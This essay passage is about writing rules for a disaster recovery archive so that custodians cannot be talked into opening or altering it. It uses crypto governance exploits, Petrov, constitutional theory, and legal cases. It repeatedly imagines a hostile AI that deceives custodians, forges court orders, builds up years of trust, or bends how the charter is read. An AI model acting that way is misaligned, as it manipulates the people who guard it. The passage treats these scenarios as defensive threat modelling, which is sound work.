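Unlike Compound, Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to keep a steady value, had an emergency exit. Its members' voting power depended on how much they had deposited. The exit let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours instead of following the standard process, according to Halborn's *Explained*.

*Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022) describes how an attacker borrowed nearly $1 billion on 17 April 2022, after their proposals had already waited the required 24 hours. The loan gave them 67% of the votes, which they used to approve a transfer of other people's deposits to themselves. The development team's statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), puts the theft at about $77 million. The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* gives a total loss of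 $182 million.

The attacker needed the majority only for an instant because, as the security firm Sigma Prime explains, nothing delayed an emergency decision once the votes were in. The 24-hour wait came before the decisive votes, when the proposals may have looked harmless. Nobody persuaded Beanstalk's members, but a hostile AI could exploit the same lack of delay after a decision. It would have to keep five custodians convinced only until they had turned their keys.

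Founders can close the gap by putting the wait after the vote and requiring custodians to confirm their decision when it ends. Suppose all five members of a quorum must confirm three days later, after separate checks. If each deceived custodian has an 80% chance of still being deceived, independently of the others, all five will confirm only 33% of the time. In a real emergency, where each has a 95% chance of still being sure, all five will confirm 77% of the time, so the archive will wrongly stay shut in nearly a quarter of those cases.

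Beanstalk's leaders admitted that their way of counting votes had made the theft possible, because deposits made moments earlier counted like any others. In an archive, a custodian appointed after the crisis began would be like a borrowed vote, so a charter could let only people who were custodians before the crisis use the exit. An outside firm had audited Beanstalk's program but said it had finished before the flaw was introduced. Founders who add an exit late in drafting a charter also risk introducing a flaw after the reviewers have finished.

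### An exit that nobody had written

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a programming mistake to move members' money into an offshoot of the fund. Todd's *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* puts the amount at about $50 million. On 17 June, Buterin (2016) announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker couldn't withdraw the money for about 27 days, even if nobody intervened, because the fund's rules imposed a wait on every new offshoot.

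Honest members had to go through the same procedure to withdraw their money. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), a computer scientist who taught at Cornell University at the time recalls fearing, before the attack, that the waiting periods and voting rounds would end in catastrophe. They inconvenienced members, but they also delayed the thief. A delay works against whoever needs to act next, which was the attacker at The DAO and the people with a repair at Compound. So a delay suits an archive while its contents are sound and nobody needs them, but becomes dangerous once the contents are no longer sound or someone needs them.

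Ethereum's developers spent the time arguing about what to do. One week in, Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on the "surprising amount of debate" it took to reach agreement. A milder proposal would only have frozen the money. The more drastic one was a hard fork, a change to the ledger that binds only those who install the new software. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that there was no right decision and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the choice.

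The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the first warning, and the stolen money was still where the attacker had put it. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), the fork moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a program that paid members back. Roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, adopted the new version. The rest kept the old ledger, which survives as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic.

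Supporters of the fork argued that a loss this large could derail a young project, as The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* explains. The minority argued, according to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, that Ethereum had promised "unstoppable applications", that Ethereum's own program had no fault to fix, and that 70% of the lost money had already been recovered by other means. The Block reports that 85% of a vote by ether holders favoured the fork, but Ethereum Classic calls the vote "highly questionable".

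Founders who leave out an exit should expect people to make one if they become desperate enough, perhaps with a drill. An improvised exit is dangerous because people have to agree on the rules for using it during the crisis. In the dispute over the theft, nobody had settled beforehand who was entitled to rewrite the ledger or how large a majority they needed, so people argued about that too. Todd complained at the time of pressure on the community to support a fork, including what looked to him like veiled threats against opponents. A hostile AI could exploit a month of argument among frightened people with no agreed way to end it. By writing an exit into the rules, the founders can at least decide in advance whose agreement is needed.

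The split did leave the minority with the record they wanted. If an archive has several copies in different places, custodians who distrust an emergency alteration could likewise keep their copies unaltered. This wouldn't protect a secret design, which stops being secret as soon as anyone opens one copy.

### A delay that disappeared in a routine change

On 1 April 2026, thieves emptied Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, in roughly 12 minutes. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* puts the loss at $295 million. Less than a week earlier, Drift had removed a delay that might have prevented the theft.

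Ordinary proposals at Drift took eight days, with four days of voting by token holders followed by two waits of two days each, according to Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing*. In an emergency, a Security Council of at least five people could bypass that vote. On 26 or 27 March (accounts differ), Drift moved the council's powers to a new arrangement in which any two of five members could act with no waiting period. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* quotes Drift as saying it had planned the move because a council member had changed.

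Meanwhile, people posing as a trading firm had spent six months getting to know Drift's staff. In a statement about the attack, Drift says the group met its contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited over $1 million of their own money. By the end of March they had tricked two council members into approving orders that looked routine and wouldn't expire. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* compares these approvals to a "blank cheque".

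TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* argues that removing the delay left no time for somebody to notice the orders and intervene. That is plausible, because the orders raised withdrawal limits to extreme levels, which is harder to overlook than a small coding error like Compound's. Even a one-day delay would have lasted 120 times as long as the theft. But it would have helped only if somebody read the pending orders and had the power to cancel them.

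Drift's case is the closest of these to an archive's problem, because the attackers deceived the people who held the emergency power. Drift's staff had met the attackers face to face. Meeting in person protects custodians from faked video calls but not from human accomplices, whom a hostile AI could hire or deceive. Keeping custodians' names private may not help much either. Blockworks found no public list of the council's members in Drift's constitution, its forum or its reports on the incident, yet the attackers reached two of them.

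Drift describes the change as routine, and an archive could also lose a delay without anyone noticing. Custodians might issue new keys after a colleague retires and forget to set the lock's timer again. A charter can guard against deliberate removals by letting an order to shorten a delay take effect only after the full existing delay has passed. It can guard against forgetfulness by requiring a test of the lock after every change of custodian. It should also forbid custodians to sign emergency approvals in advance. Each approval should name its emergency and lapse within days.

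### What Stanislav Petrov did

The best argument for trusting a person's judgement comes from the Cold War, not from software-run organisations. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow where the Soviet military watched for American missile launches. The satellite system reported a missile, then four more. According to the National Security Archive, his job was to alert his superiors for an immediate counter-strike. Instead, he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He says in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that 23 minutes passed before he realised no missile was coming.

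An officer who followed the procedure would have passed a false alarm to people who might have responded by starting a nuclear war. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only one in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. The people who wrote the procedure presumably didn't foresee this fault, and no other safeguard had caught it by the time the alarm reached him. Founders who forbid all discretion accept the risk that their charter will one day require a similar mistake and nobody will be free to disobey it.

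Petrov's single success doesn't show how often officers in his position would judge correctly. Thirty years later, he put the odds that the alarm was false at 50–50 and admitted that he had never been sure. If he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and nobody knows what they would have done.

His choice was sensible even at those odds, though. If the attack was real, the missiles were already in the air, and his report could not stop them. It could only help his country to retaliate. If the alarm was false, the same report might have killed millions of people for nothing. Reporting a false attack was therefore much worse than failing to report a real one, so he needed to be far more than 50% sure before he reported one. (Deterrence may work better if officers are certain to report, but that is Kavka's toxin puzzle again, because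 once the missiles are flying, deterrence has already failed.)

Petrov had reasons he could assess for himself. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the main one, that he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing, although it couldn't have detected missiles until minutes later.

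A custodian who opens an archive because an AI has convinced him is in a very different position from Petrov, who disbelieved a machine. The satellite system also couldn't answer Petrov's doubts. A closer parallel would be if his screens had shown no attack and a voice on the phone had patiently explained why he must report one anyway, with excellent answers to all his questions. Few people would want an officer to have discretion to make that report.

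Petrov's choice also left others some chance to correct it. If radar had picked up missiles a few minutes later, the army could still have reacted, though with less time. Nobody can undo the release of a secret design. But keeping an archive shut can also do irreversible harm if people die before the custodians change their minds. And an adversary who wants the archive shut would benefit from a custodian who follows Petrov's example and distrusts every alarm.

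A better procedure might have made Petrov's judgment unnecessary. If it had required ground radar to confirm the satellite warning before anyone reported an attack, any of his colleagues would have given the same answer he did, though a real attack would have been reported several minutes later. Founders can write that kind of rule for the failures they foresee. For other failures, they need to give custodians discretion, and can try to limit the harm a custodian could do by using it wrongly.

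### Exits that can do less damage

#### Only closing or delaying

Petrov used his discretion to stop an alarm from going further. A charter could give each custodian similar discretion to halt an opening or alteration for a week, but never to start one. This would reduce wrongful releases, because one alert custodian could stop four deceived colleagues, but increase wrongful refusals, because an adversary would need to frighten only one person. If each of seven custodians could halt the same request once, an adversary who frightened them one after another could delay it by seven weeks. Allowing only one halt per request, renewable only by a quorum, would reduce that delay to one week.

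At Compound, a power to halt payments would have been useful on the first day. But a halt can also do harm, as the person who wrote the cancelled stopgap realised. After the theft at Beanstalk, the development team switched off voting and paused the whole system, which didn't reopen until 6 August, almost sixteen weeks later. Even a halt that starts quickly may last a long time if nobody has agreed how to end it.

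After Compound's accident, a member suggested a rollback, a way for the community to reverse a faulty change. An archive could allow rollbacks if its custodians kept every previous version. Rollbacks would limit the harm from a wrongful alteration, but a persuader could also use them to get a genuine security fix removed.

#### Asking a different body

The charter could require custodians to get agreement from people who hold no keys, perhaps a panel in another region, before using the exit. This makes wrongful release less likely and wrongful refusal more likely than if custodians decided alone. If the panel judges independently and as accurately as the custodians, the result is the same as for two reviewers in a row, with 81% of real emergencies and 9% of fake ones getting through.

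The panel, like any other reviewer, needs its own sources of information, and custodians must be able to reach it. ICANN's board could still approve a plan for the key ceremonies during the pandemic, but a disaster that creates the need for an archive may also cut off the panel. Founders therefore have to decide whether the panel's silence counts as consent or refusal. An adversary who wants the archive open will exploit the first rule by cutting the panel's communications, and one who wants it shut will exploit the second in the same way. Refusal seems the better default as long as releasing the archive wrongly is much worse than withholding it wrongly, perhaps with a second panel that custodians can reach on foot.

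#### Opening only part of the archive

An emergency exit could cover only the items that would help people most and an adversary least, such as instructions for purifying water or repairing generators. Custodians would hand out copies and leave the originals where they are. They would wrongly refuse requests for those items less often than with no exit, and the added risk of wrongful release would be limited to those items. They would still have to refuse someone who urgently needs anything else in the archive.

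Suppose that founders can pick out a part that would do half the good of the whole archive in an emergency and a twentieth of the harm in the wrong hands. With the same rates as before, and costs of 100 and 10, the exits compare as follows:

| Who decides, and what they may open | Harm prevented per real emergency | Harm caused per fake | Real emergencies needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians alone, whole archive | 9 | 30 | More than 3.3 per fake |
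| Custodians and panel, whole archive | 8.1 | 9 | More than 1.1 per fake |
| Custodians alone, selected part | 4.5 | 1.5 | More than 1 per 3 fakes |
| Custodians and panel, selected part | 4.05 | 0.45 | More than 1 per 9 fakes |

The pattern matters more than the invented inputs. Limiting the archive's contents helps more here than adding a panel, and it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement during the crisis. Founders can take years to choose what to include, with no adversary arguing with them. They may still choose badly, because a capable AI might find a use for a document that looked harmless to them.

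The people who use the exit must also be unable to change its limits. At Drift, the thieves lifted the withdrawal limits using the same powers that let the council act quickly. If custodians can use the emergency exit to change what it covers, a persuader will first ask for the waterworks manuals and then argue for adding one more item to the list.

#### Using the exit only once

Founders could let custodians use the exit only once. This would reduce wrongful release by stopping a persuader from exploiting one emergency after another, and it would keep a temporary exception from becoming a habit. But it would increase wrongful refusal afterwards, since custodians couldn't use the exit if a real emergency came later.

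How much a single-use limit on the emergency exit protects the archive depends on what the exit lets custodians do. If they open the archive and an adversary reads everything, a ban on opening it again is worthless. The limit makes more sense for accepting new material, since each use could let in another piece of corrupted code.

An adversary who wants the archive shut could also try to get the exit used up early. If custodians believe 30% of fake emergencies, there is only a 34% chance that the exit is still unused after three of them (0.7³). A small but real crisis would serve the adversary even better, because custodians who verified every fact would still use their only exception on it.

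## Can founders bind successors who read the rules differently?

If custodians may use an emergency exit only once, somebody has to decide whether a past event, such as a flood in 2051, counted as a use. The founders may be dead by then, and the custodians applying the limit may never have met them. After a few decades, a charter that began as a promise people made to themselves has become a set of instructions from strangers. Successors could follow every word of it in good faith and still do something the founders would have hated.

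### Binding oneself and binding other people

Ulysses bound himself when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Writers on constitutions have long hoped that a whole society could bind itself in the same way. Spinoza, whom Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), compared a king's fundamental laws to the order Ulysses gave his crew. In this comparison, the king's ministers obey him when they refuse a later command that breaks those laws.

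Elster had come close to this view himself in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where he suggested that voters use periodic elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. By 2000 he thought this had been a mistake, because a constitution may bind people other than its authors and because it may not have the power to bind anyone.

The first reason is that a person struggling with temptation has a part that plans for the long term and can restrain the rest, but a society does not. A society, Elster writes, has "neither an ego nor an id". It contains groups with different views, and none of them has an inherent claim to speak for everyone. The second reason is that a society usually has nobody outside it who can restrain it, whereas a drinker can hand his car keys to somebody else. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could bind a society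 as the ropes bound Ulysses, and why a popular president would obey constitutional limits that stand in his way.

An archive can bind its members more firmly than a constitution can, because vault doors, destroyed keys and outside courts can restrain custodians whether or not they agree. The problem of binding other people is harder to solve. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, argues that both of Elster's worries depend on the false belief that a commitment is real only if the committed person chose it, when people are often committed by things outside their control. Even if that is right, it shows only that founders can bind their successors, not that they should.

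Custodians are in one way easier to bind fairly than citizens, because they can read the charter before taking the job and resign if they come to dislike it. But the survivors who would suffer from a wrongful refusal never agreed to the charter.

#### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wrote *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails for another reason. Ulysses wants to join the Sirens because he is enchanted, but when citizens disagree about what a right requires, neither side is enchanted. A rule that entrenches an earlier majority's answer therefore lets one side of an honest disagreement keep winning, rather than protecting society from weakness.

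Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out two more of Waldron's points. The first is that panics are short, so a delay could deal with them and still leave the final decision to the majority. The second is that Ulysses' crew had one exact instruction, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles, so they use their own judgement more than they carry out an order.

Waldron illustrates the last problem with a drinker who gives a friend his car keys and tells him not to return them. Then the drinker's child falls ill, and everybody else at the party is drunk or has no licence, so the friend has to decide what the order was for.

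Both objections apply to an archive. Suppose that in 2055, after years of calm study and no contact with any persuader, the custodians conclude that they should publish all the archive's designs. Like Verbeek's Mark as an adult, they aren't suffering a lapse, so a charter that forbids publication merely enforces the founders' opinion.

#### A reply for founders

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework that people ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living. His answer, as Kis summarises it, is that a group can't decide anything while its way of deciding is open to challenge. The DAO's members, for example, had to argue about who could reverse a theft while the stolen money was on hold. Waldron replies that settling a procedure in advance isn't really precommitment, since it doesn't rule out any particular result.

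Kis tries to close this gap. He says founders only have to claim that one way of deciding is more likely than another to give the right answer, not that their successors will be irrational. People who disagree about every individual case might still accept that claim. He compares an elected assembly with a popular vote. One voter among millions has little reason to study a complicated issue, because her vote will almost certainly not settle it. A representative's vote has a realistic chance of mattering, studying issues is her job, and taxpayers pay for her experts.

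A founder could make the same kind of claim to the custodians of 2055. She could say that she doesn't know whether they should open the vault, but that they are more likely to be right if they test the machines themselves and decide separately than if they decide while somebody is talking to them. They could agree with that even if they thought she was wrong about nearly everything else.

This defence works well for rules about how to decide, such as a quorum or a compulsory test. It is much weaker for a rule like "never publish the designs", which settles a question that the successors may understand better than the founders did. It also holds only as long as the procedure is better. If anyone can fake the stored test by 2055, custodians who still rely on it are following a worse procedure out of loyalty.

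### How a rule changes while its words stay the same

A successor who fully accepts the charter must still interpret it. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart also gave harder cases, including bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes (quoted in Kendrick 2023, *The Dynamics of Open Texture*). He called the clear applications the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

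Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from a real case. In 1931 the US Supreme Court decided that an aeroplane wasn't a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states, although plenty of people would call it one.

Philosophers say that a word like "vehicle" has open texture. The term comes from a 1945 paper by Friedrich Waismann, and Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart* that the German original means the porosity of concepts. Kendrick defines a word as having open texture if, for some object, neither usage nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Careful drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases but can't remove them all, because a charter's definitions are also made of words.

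Suppose founders write a charter in 2027 that lets custodians open the archive on "a trusted request". They have in mind a letter from the regional water authority, signed by an engineer whom one of the custodians knows. By 2055 the authority has merged with another and nobody writes letters. A request arrives from the AI assistant that has helped the custodians run the building for ten years without a serious mistake. Everyone would call the assistant trusted, in the ordinary sense of the word in 2055. Nobody has altered the charter, but it now seems to clearly allow a request the founders never pictured.

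A persuader could help such a change along just by being useful for those ten years, without ever mentioning the charter.

#### Reading by text or by purpose

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, answered Hart in the same year. He asked what should happen if local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in everyday speech, but it is not obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller believed that people always rely on a rule's purpose, even in easy cases. Readers know without thinking that a noisy car has to stay outside, whether the rule exists for quiet or for safety.

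Legal theorists haven't settled the dispute. One reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss work they admire, was convinced that Hart was right before reading Schauer's article and sided with Fuller afterward.

For an archive, the choice matters because each way of reading gives a persuader something to work with, whichever outcome it wants:

| How custodians read "trusted request" | A persuader's case for opening | A persuader's case for keeping it shut |
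|---|---|---|
| By its text | You trust this assistant, and it has made a request | The engineer comes from a new authority that nobody trusts yet |
| By its purpose | The founders wanted people to recover, and they can't without the archive | The founders feared deception above all, and this may be one |

If custodians read the rules literally, a persuader has to find a loophole. A capable AI would search thoroughly, but the founders can search beforehand, and a loophole either exists or doesn't. Custodians who read the rules by their purpose give the persuader more to argue with. The founders had several conflicting purposes, so it can choose the one that suits its request and argue that the words were only a rough means to that end. Literal reading, however, can be too strict, since it turns away the honest engineer because her employer has a new name.

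Custodians could combine the two by following the words except where the purpose requires them to refuse something the words allow. The trusted assistant would then fail, because the founders plainly meant a person free of any hostile control. This approach reduces wrongful release but increases wrongful refusal. The renamed authority's engineer still fails on the text, and an adversary who wants the archive shut can cite the founders' fears against anyone who passes it.

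*Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), a direct reply to Waldron, defends a more flexible approach to charters of rights. It treats them like the common law, whose meaning develops case by case. Custodians who read their charter this way could gradually correct the founders' mistakes. But courts hear thousands of cases brought by people with opposed interests, while an archive may get three requests in thirty years. An adversary could make all three, each slightly bolder than the last, and so choose the cases from which the custodians build their precedents.

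### The paintings that were to stay on their walls

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings, including 181 by Renoir and 69 by Cézanne. In 1922 he set up a foundation in Merion, outside Philadelphia, to teach people how to look at art. His trust document banned loans and sales and required every picture to stay where it hung when he and his wife died.

Barnes died in 1951. He had restricted the endowment to conservative investments such as government bonds, and inflation reduced its value. Lawsuits in the 1990s used up more of the money, and local rules limited the number of paying visitors. In 2002 the trustees asked a court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board from five members to fifteen. Three large charities had offered to help raise $150 million if the court agreed.

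American courts can let trustees depart from a founder's instructions when circumstances he didn't foresee would otherwise defeat his purpose. Judge Stanley Ott first asked whether a less drastic step would be enough, such as selling property outside the displayed collection. After further hearings, he concluded in December 2004 that it wouldn't, and he allowed the move. He treated teaching art as the purpose and the building in Merion as a means to it.

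Much of what Barnes established survived. The new gallery, which opened in 2012, reproduces the old rooms and hangs the pictures in his arrangement, and the foundation still owns the collection. The ban on lending lasted until 2023, when a court relaxed it too.

Barnes's caution helped to undo his rule, because the clause protecting his money from bad investments left too little to keep the paintings where they were. An archive's founders could make the same mistake by forbidding custodians to sell land or accept outside funds, which could leave them dependent on the first wealthy outsider who offers help. The charities were entitled to set conditions on their gift. A hostile AI with money or human backers could also set conditions, and custodians who couldn't afford to repair the roof would have to consider them.

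The court also heard too little from the other side. Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose office is supposed to protect the public's interest in charitable trusts, supported the trustees, and Ott criticised the office for doing little to test their evidence. A judge who hears one well-prepared case and no serious opposition is in much the same position as a custodian alone with a persuader. Founders could pay an advocate to defend the charter as written, whatever the advocate's own view, whenever anyone proposes to depart from it.

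If the trustees had been wrong to move the pictures, somebody could have returned them to Merion, but custodians could not take back a released design.

### The interviews that a college could not keep sealed

Between 2001 and 2006, researchers for Boston College's Belfast Project recorded former members of the IRA and of loyalist armed groups talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland. Some described serious crimes. The interviewees signed forms that restricted access to their recordings until their deaths, unless they agreed to an earlier release.

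The college's contract with the project's director, Ed Moloney, required him to offer interviewees a guarantee "to the extent American law allows". The forms the interviewees signed left out those words. The college and the interviewees were therefore relying on different promises from the beginning, and nobody found out until a government wanted the tapes.

That happened in 2011, when American prosecutors issued subpoenas on behalf of the British authorities. Police were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the IRA had abducted in 1972. The college handed over the recordings of Brendan Hughes, a former IRA commander who had already died, and fought in court to withhold the others.

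The promise protected each speaker for life, so giving up Hughes's tapes after he died was consistent with its text. But he had talked about people who were still alive, and if the promise was meant to keep the recordings from harming anyone living, his death made little difference to that purpose. A charter that seals material "until the author's death" would have the same gap.

The researchers argued that disclosure would endanger people and make such histories impossible to collect. The courts held that a promise of confidentiality doesn't excuse anyone from producing evidence for a criminal investigation. A federal judge ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews under the second set of subpoenas. In 2013 the appeals court in Boston cut this to 11, because the rest weren't relevant to the murder.

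Most of the archive therefore stayed sealed, and the college later offered to return the recordings to the people who had made them. In 2019 a judge in Belfast refused to let prosecutors use the tapes as evidence against one of the speakers, but the police had already listened to them.

The argument that prevailed against Boston College's promise was about who had authority over the college, and the college's own opinion of the promise hardly mattered. Custodians of a recovery archive might likewise resist every appeal and then obey a court order because they are law-abiding. A hostile AI could try to mislead the court, where nobody may be expecting it, or could forge the order. Custodians who have agreed to obey any court should at least go to the court in person and ask whether it issued the order.

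A hard commitment would have resisted better. If each interviewee had kept the key and the college had held only encrypted recordings, the college couldn't have handed over anything readable. But that would also have obstructed a murder inquiry. Someone who thinks the police were entitled to the tapes will think the promise went too far and the court corrected it. Founders who lock an archive against every court should expect that they will one day obstruct a court that is right.

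### When the authors change their own rule

Barnes was dead when the court reinterpreted his wishes, but the AI company Anthropic revised its own promise in under three years. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

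Anthropic reasoned that the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace of development. Critics replied that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and that a promise to pause is worth having only if it holds when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage. The original policy had allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being close to causing a catastrophe, which is a much higher bar than ordinary competition.

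The company interpreted its pledge according to the pledge's purpose. If the pledge existed to make the world safer, and keeping it no longer did so, dropping it could seem more faithful than keeping it. The critics also looked to the pledge's purpose, but they thought it existed to withstand exactly this pressure. Both sides can be sincere, and the wording of the pledge doesn't settle which is right.

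A persuader could put the same argument to a custodian. "Two other archives have already released these designs," it might say, "so the adversary has them, and by keeping yours shut you only harm the people who depend on you." If the other archives have released the designs, the conclusion may well be right. Custodians can check this, and should do so before they consider the rest of the argument. But founders who want a rule to apply even when custodians face less careful competitors need to write that down. Otherwise their successors will reasonably assume nobody foresaw such competition.

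Anthropic made this change within its own rules. Its board could amend the policy, so the pledge was a soft commitment from the start.

### Changing the charter lawfully

A persuader can get around a rule by getting it changed, and it can keep trying for years. Suppose custodians may amend the charter at an annual meeting, and a persuader has a 5% chance each year of getting a harmful amendment passed. Over twenty years, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Once the amendment passes, the more conscientious custodians are, the more faithfully they will carry it out.

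#### Clauses that nobody may amend

Founders could forbid any change to the most important rules. But Elster pointed out that a constitution nobody can change may force people to follow it into disaster, while allowing changes to avoid that may leave it unable to prevent the disasters it was written for. For example, an archive's charter might require a test that runs only on a machine nobody has made for thirty years. If no one may amend that clause, custodians must either refuse everybody for ever or disobey, and people who have disobeyed once for a good reason may find it easier to do so again.

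Unamendable clauses are also weaker than they look. Portugal's 1976 constitution protected certain principles from amendment, including collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament amended the list of protected principles to remove collective ownership. Founders can prevent this by making the amendment clause itself unamendable, but they can't stop successors from reinterpreting that clause.

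El Salvador's constitution forbids any amendment to its principle that the presidency must change hands. In May 2021 the legislature replaced the judges who interpret the constitution. That September, without any amendment to the protected principle, the new judges ruled that the sitting president could stand for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. Merino Menjivar (2021), in *When Judges Unbound Ulysses*, compares the judges' decision to untying Ulysses. Similarly, an adversary that can choose who interprets an archive's charter has little need to amend it.

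Thomas Jefferson preferred the opposite policy. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and he calculated that a constitution should expire after nineteen years unless the next generation adopted it afresh. For an archive, this would partly answer Waldron, since each generation of custodians would keep rules it had chosen. But a persuader would know years in advance when the charter would lapse. It could spend those years encouraging custodians to disagree about the replacement, then make its request when no rules applied. A safer version would keep the old charter in force until the custodians agreed on a new one, but whenever they couldn't agree, they would again be living under the founders' rules.

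#### Waiting before a change takes effect

Waldron's remark about short panics suggests a middle course, in which custodians may change any rule, but only slowly. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. An archive could require two votes several years apart, with new custodians joining in between.

Replacing custodians between votes matters more than the length of the wait. If the same seven people vote twice and the persuader has kept talking to them, the second vote may add very little. A largely new group works more like a second independent reviewer. That advantage shrinks if the first group chooses the second, because people who already favour a change will tend to recruit others who do.

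As at Compound, the wait would also delay honest corrections. If custodians discover in the first year of a disaster that the charter names a water authority that no longer exists, they can't wait until the fifth year to fix it. Founders might let custodians tighten rules quickly and loosen them slowly, on the grounds that a mistaken restriction is less dangerous than a mistaken release. But a persuader who wants the archive shut could then spread alarming rumours, each of which might lead custodians to add a restriction in a week that would take years to remove.

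#### Giving the interpretation to somebody else

Founders could also have a separate panel decide what terms such as "trusted request" cover, leaving the custodians to decide only whether a given case fits. An adversary would then have to mislead two groups. The panel could avoid direct persuasion by answering general questions in writing and never hearing from anyone who wants the archive opened. It would still depend on the custodians to describe the problem fairly, and a persuaded custodian might word the question so that only one answer seemed sensible.

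Enlarging such a panel can make it less reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Kis objects that the proof assumes each voter stays equally well informed, when people in a larger group have less reason to study the question. Suppose three interpreters study the charter closely and are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. If five interpreters each read less and are right only 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time.

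El Salvador's experience suggests that how members join and leave the panel matters at least as much as its size. If custodians appoint the interpreters, anyone who persuades the custodians can soon obtain a favorable interpretation. The founders could instead let an outside body fill one of three seats every four years and forbid it to remove members early. To gain two friendly interpreters, an adversary would then have to influence two appointments four years apart or persuade members already on the panel.

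## What should the charter of a recovery archive say?

Once founders have decided who may amend and interpret their charter, they can start drafting it from the rules that several archives meant to survive disasters have published about who may take things out.

### Three archives on Svalbard

Norway owns the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a set of chambers in a frozen mountain on an Arctic archipelago. The vault holds duplicates of more than 1.3 million seed samples from genebanks (crop seed collections) around the world. According to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation*, the Norwegian agriculture ministry has overall responsibility for the vault, and NordGen, a regional genebank, manages it. A state agency looks after the building, and the Crop Trust, an international organisation, pays part of the running costs. Nobody works there permanently. NordGen's *Frequently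 Asked Questions* says that NordGen sends staff when the vault opens for deposits, and that only they may handle the boxes.

The seed vault's custodians may not look inside the deposited boxes. Each genebank still owns the seeds it deposits. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), a genebank can withdraw its seeds at any time by written notice listing the boxes, and the ministry must return the seeds within a year. The ministry may hand them only to the depositor, its legal successor or someone the depositor chooses. A depositor can also tell the ministry to dispose of its seeds.

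The first withdrawal from the Svalbard seed vault came in 2015. ICARDA, a research centre for farming in dry areas, had moved its headquarters from Aleppo to Beirut because of the Syrian civil war. Reuters' *Syrian war spurs first withdrawal from doomsday seed vault* (2015) reports that ICARDA's genebank near Aleppo still had a working cold store but could no longer grow seeds and send them abroad. ICARDA asked for part of its deposit back, and in September 38,073 samples left for Lebanon and Morocco. It planted them and made two more withdrawals, in 2017 and 2019. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) reports that by 2019 ICARDA had redeposited 42,729 samples, most grown from the returned seeds.

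The Arctic World Archive, in a disused coal mine nearby, stores data on film that nobody can rewrite. An independent foundation has run it since 2025, and the mine's owner controls who gets in. Only the depositor can retrieve data. Staff read the film and put a copy online for the depositor to download, which the archive says takes up to five working days. The archive may also exhibit what it holds unless the depositor objects. Depositors who object can have their data kept confidential, and the archive has a second vault for such material at a secret location.

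The mine also houses the closest thing to a recovery archive of software. GitHub, a company that hosts programmers' projects, stored a snapshot there of all the public projects that were active on its site on 2 February 2020. GitHub's *FAQ* explains that the public can't access this copy and that GitHub can't remove anything from it. Any security flaw found later therefore stays in the archived version. GitHub plans to consider every five years whether to add another snapshot.

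### Do these rules expect a persuader?

None of the published rules mentions a hostile AI. GitHub discusses climate change, natural disasters and intruders. The Arctic World Archive's founder lists terrorism, war and hackers in the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*. The people who run these vaults may well make checks they don't publish.

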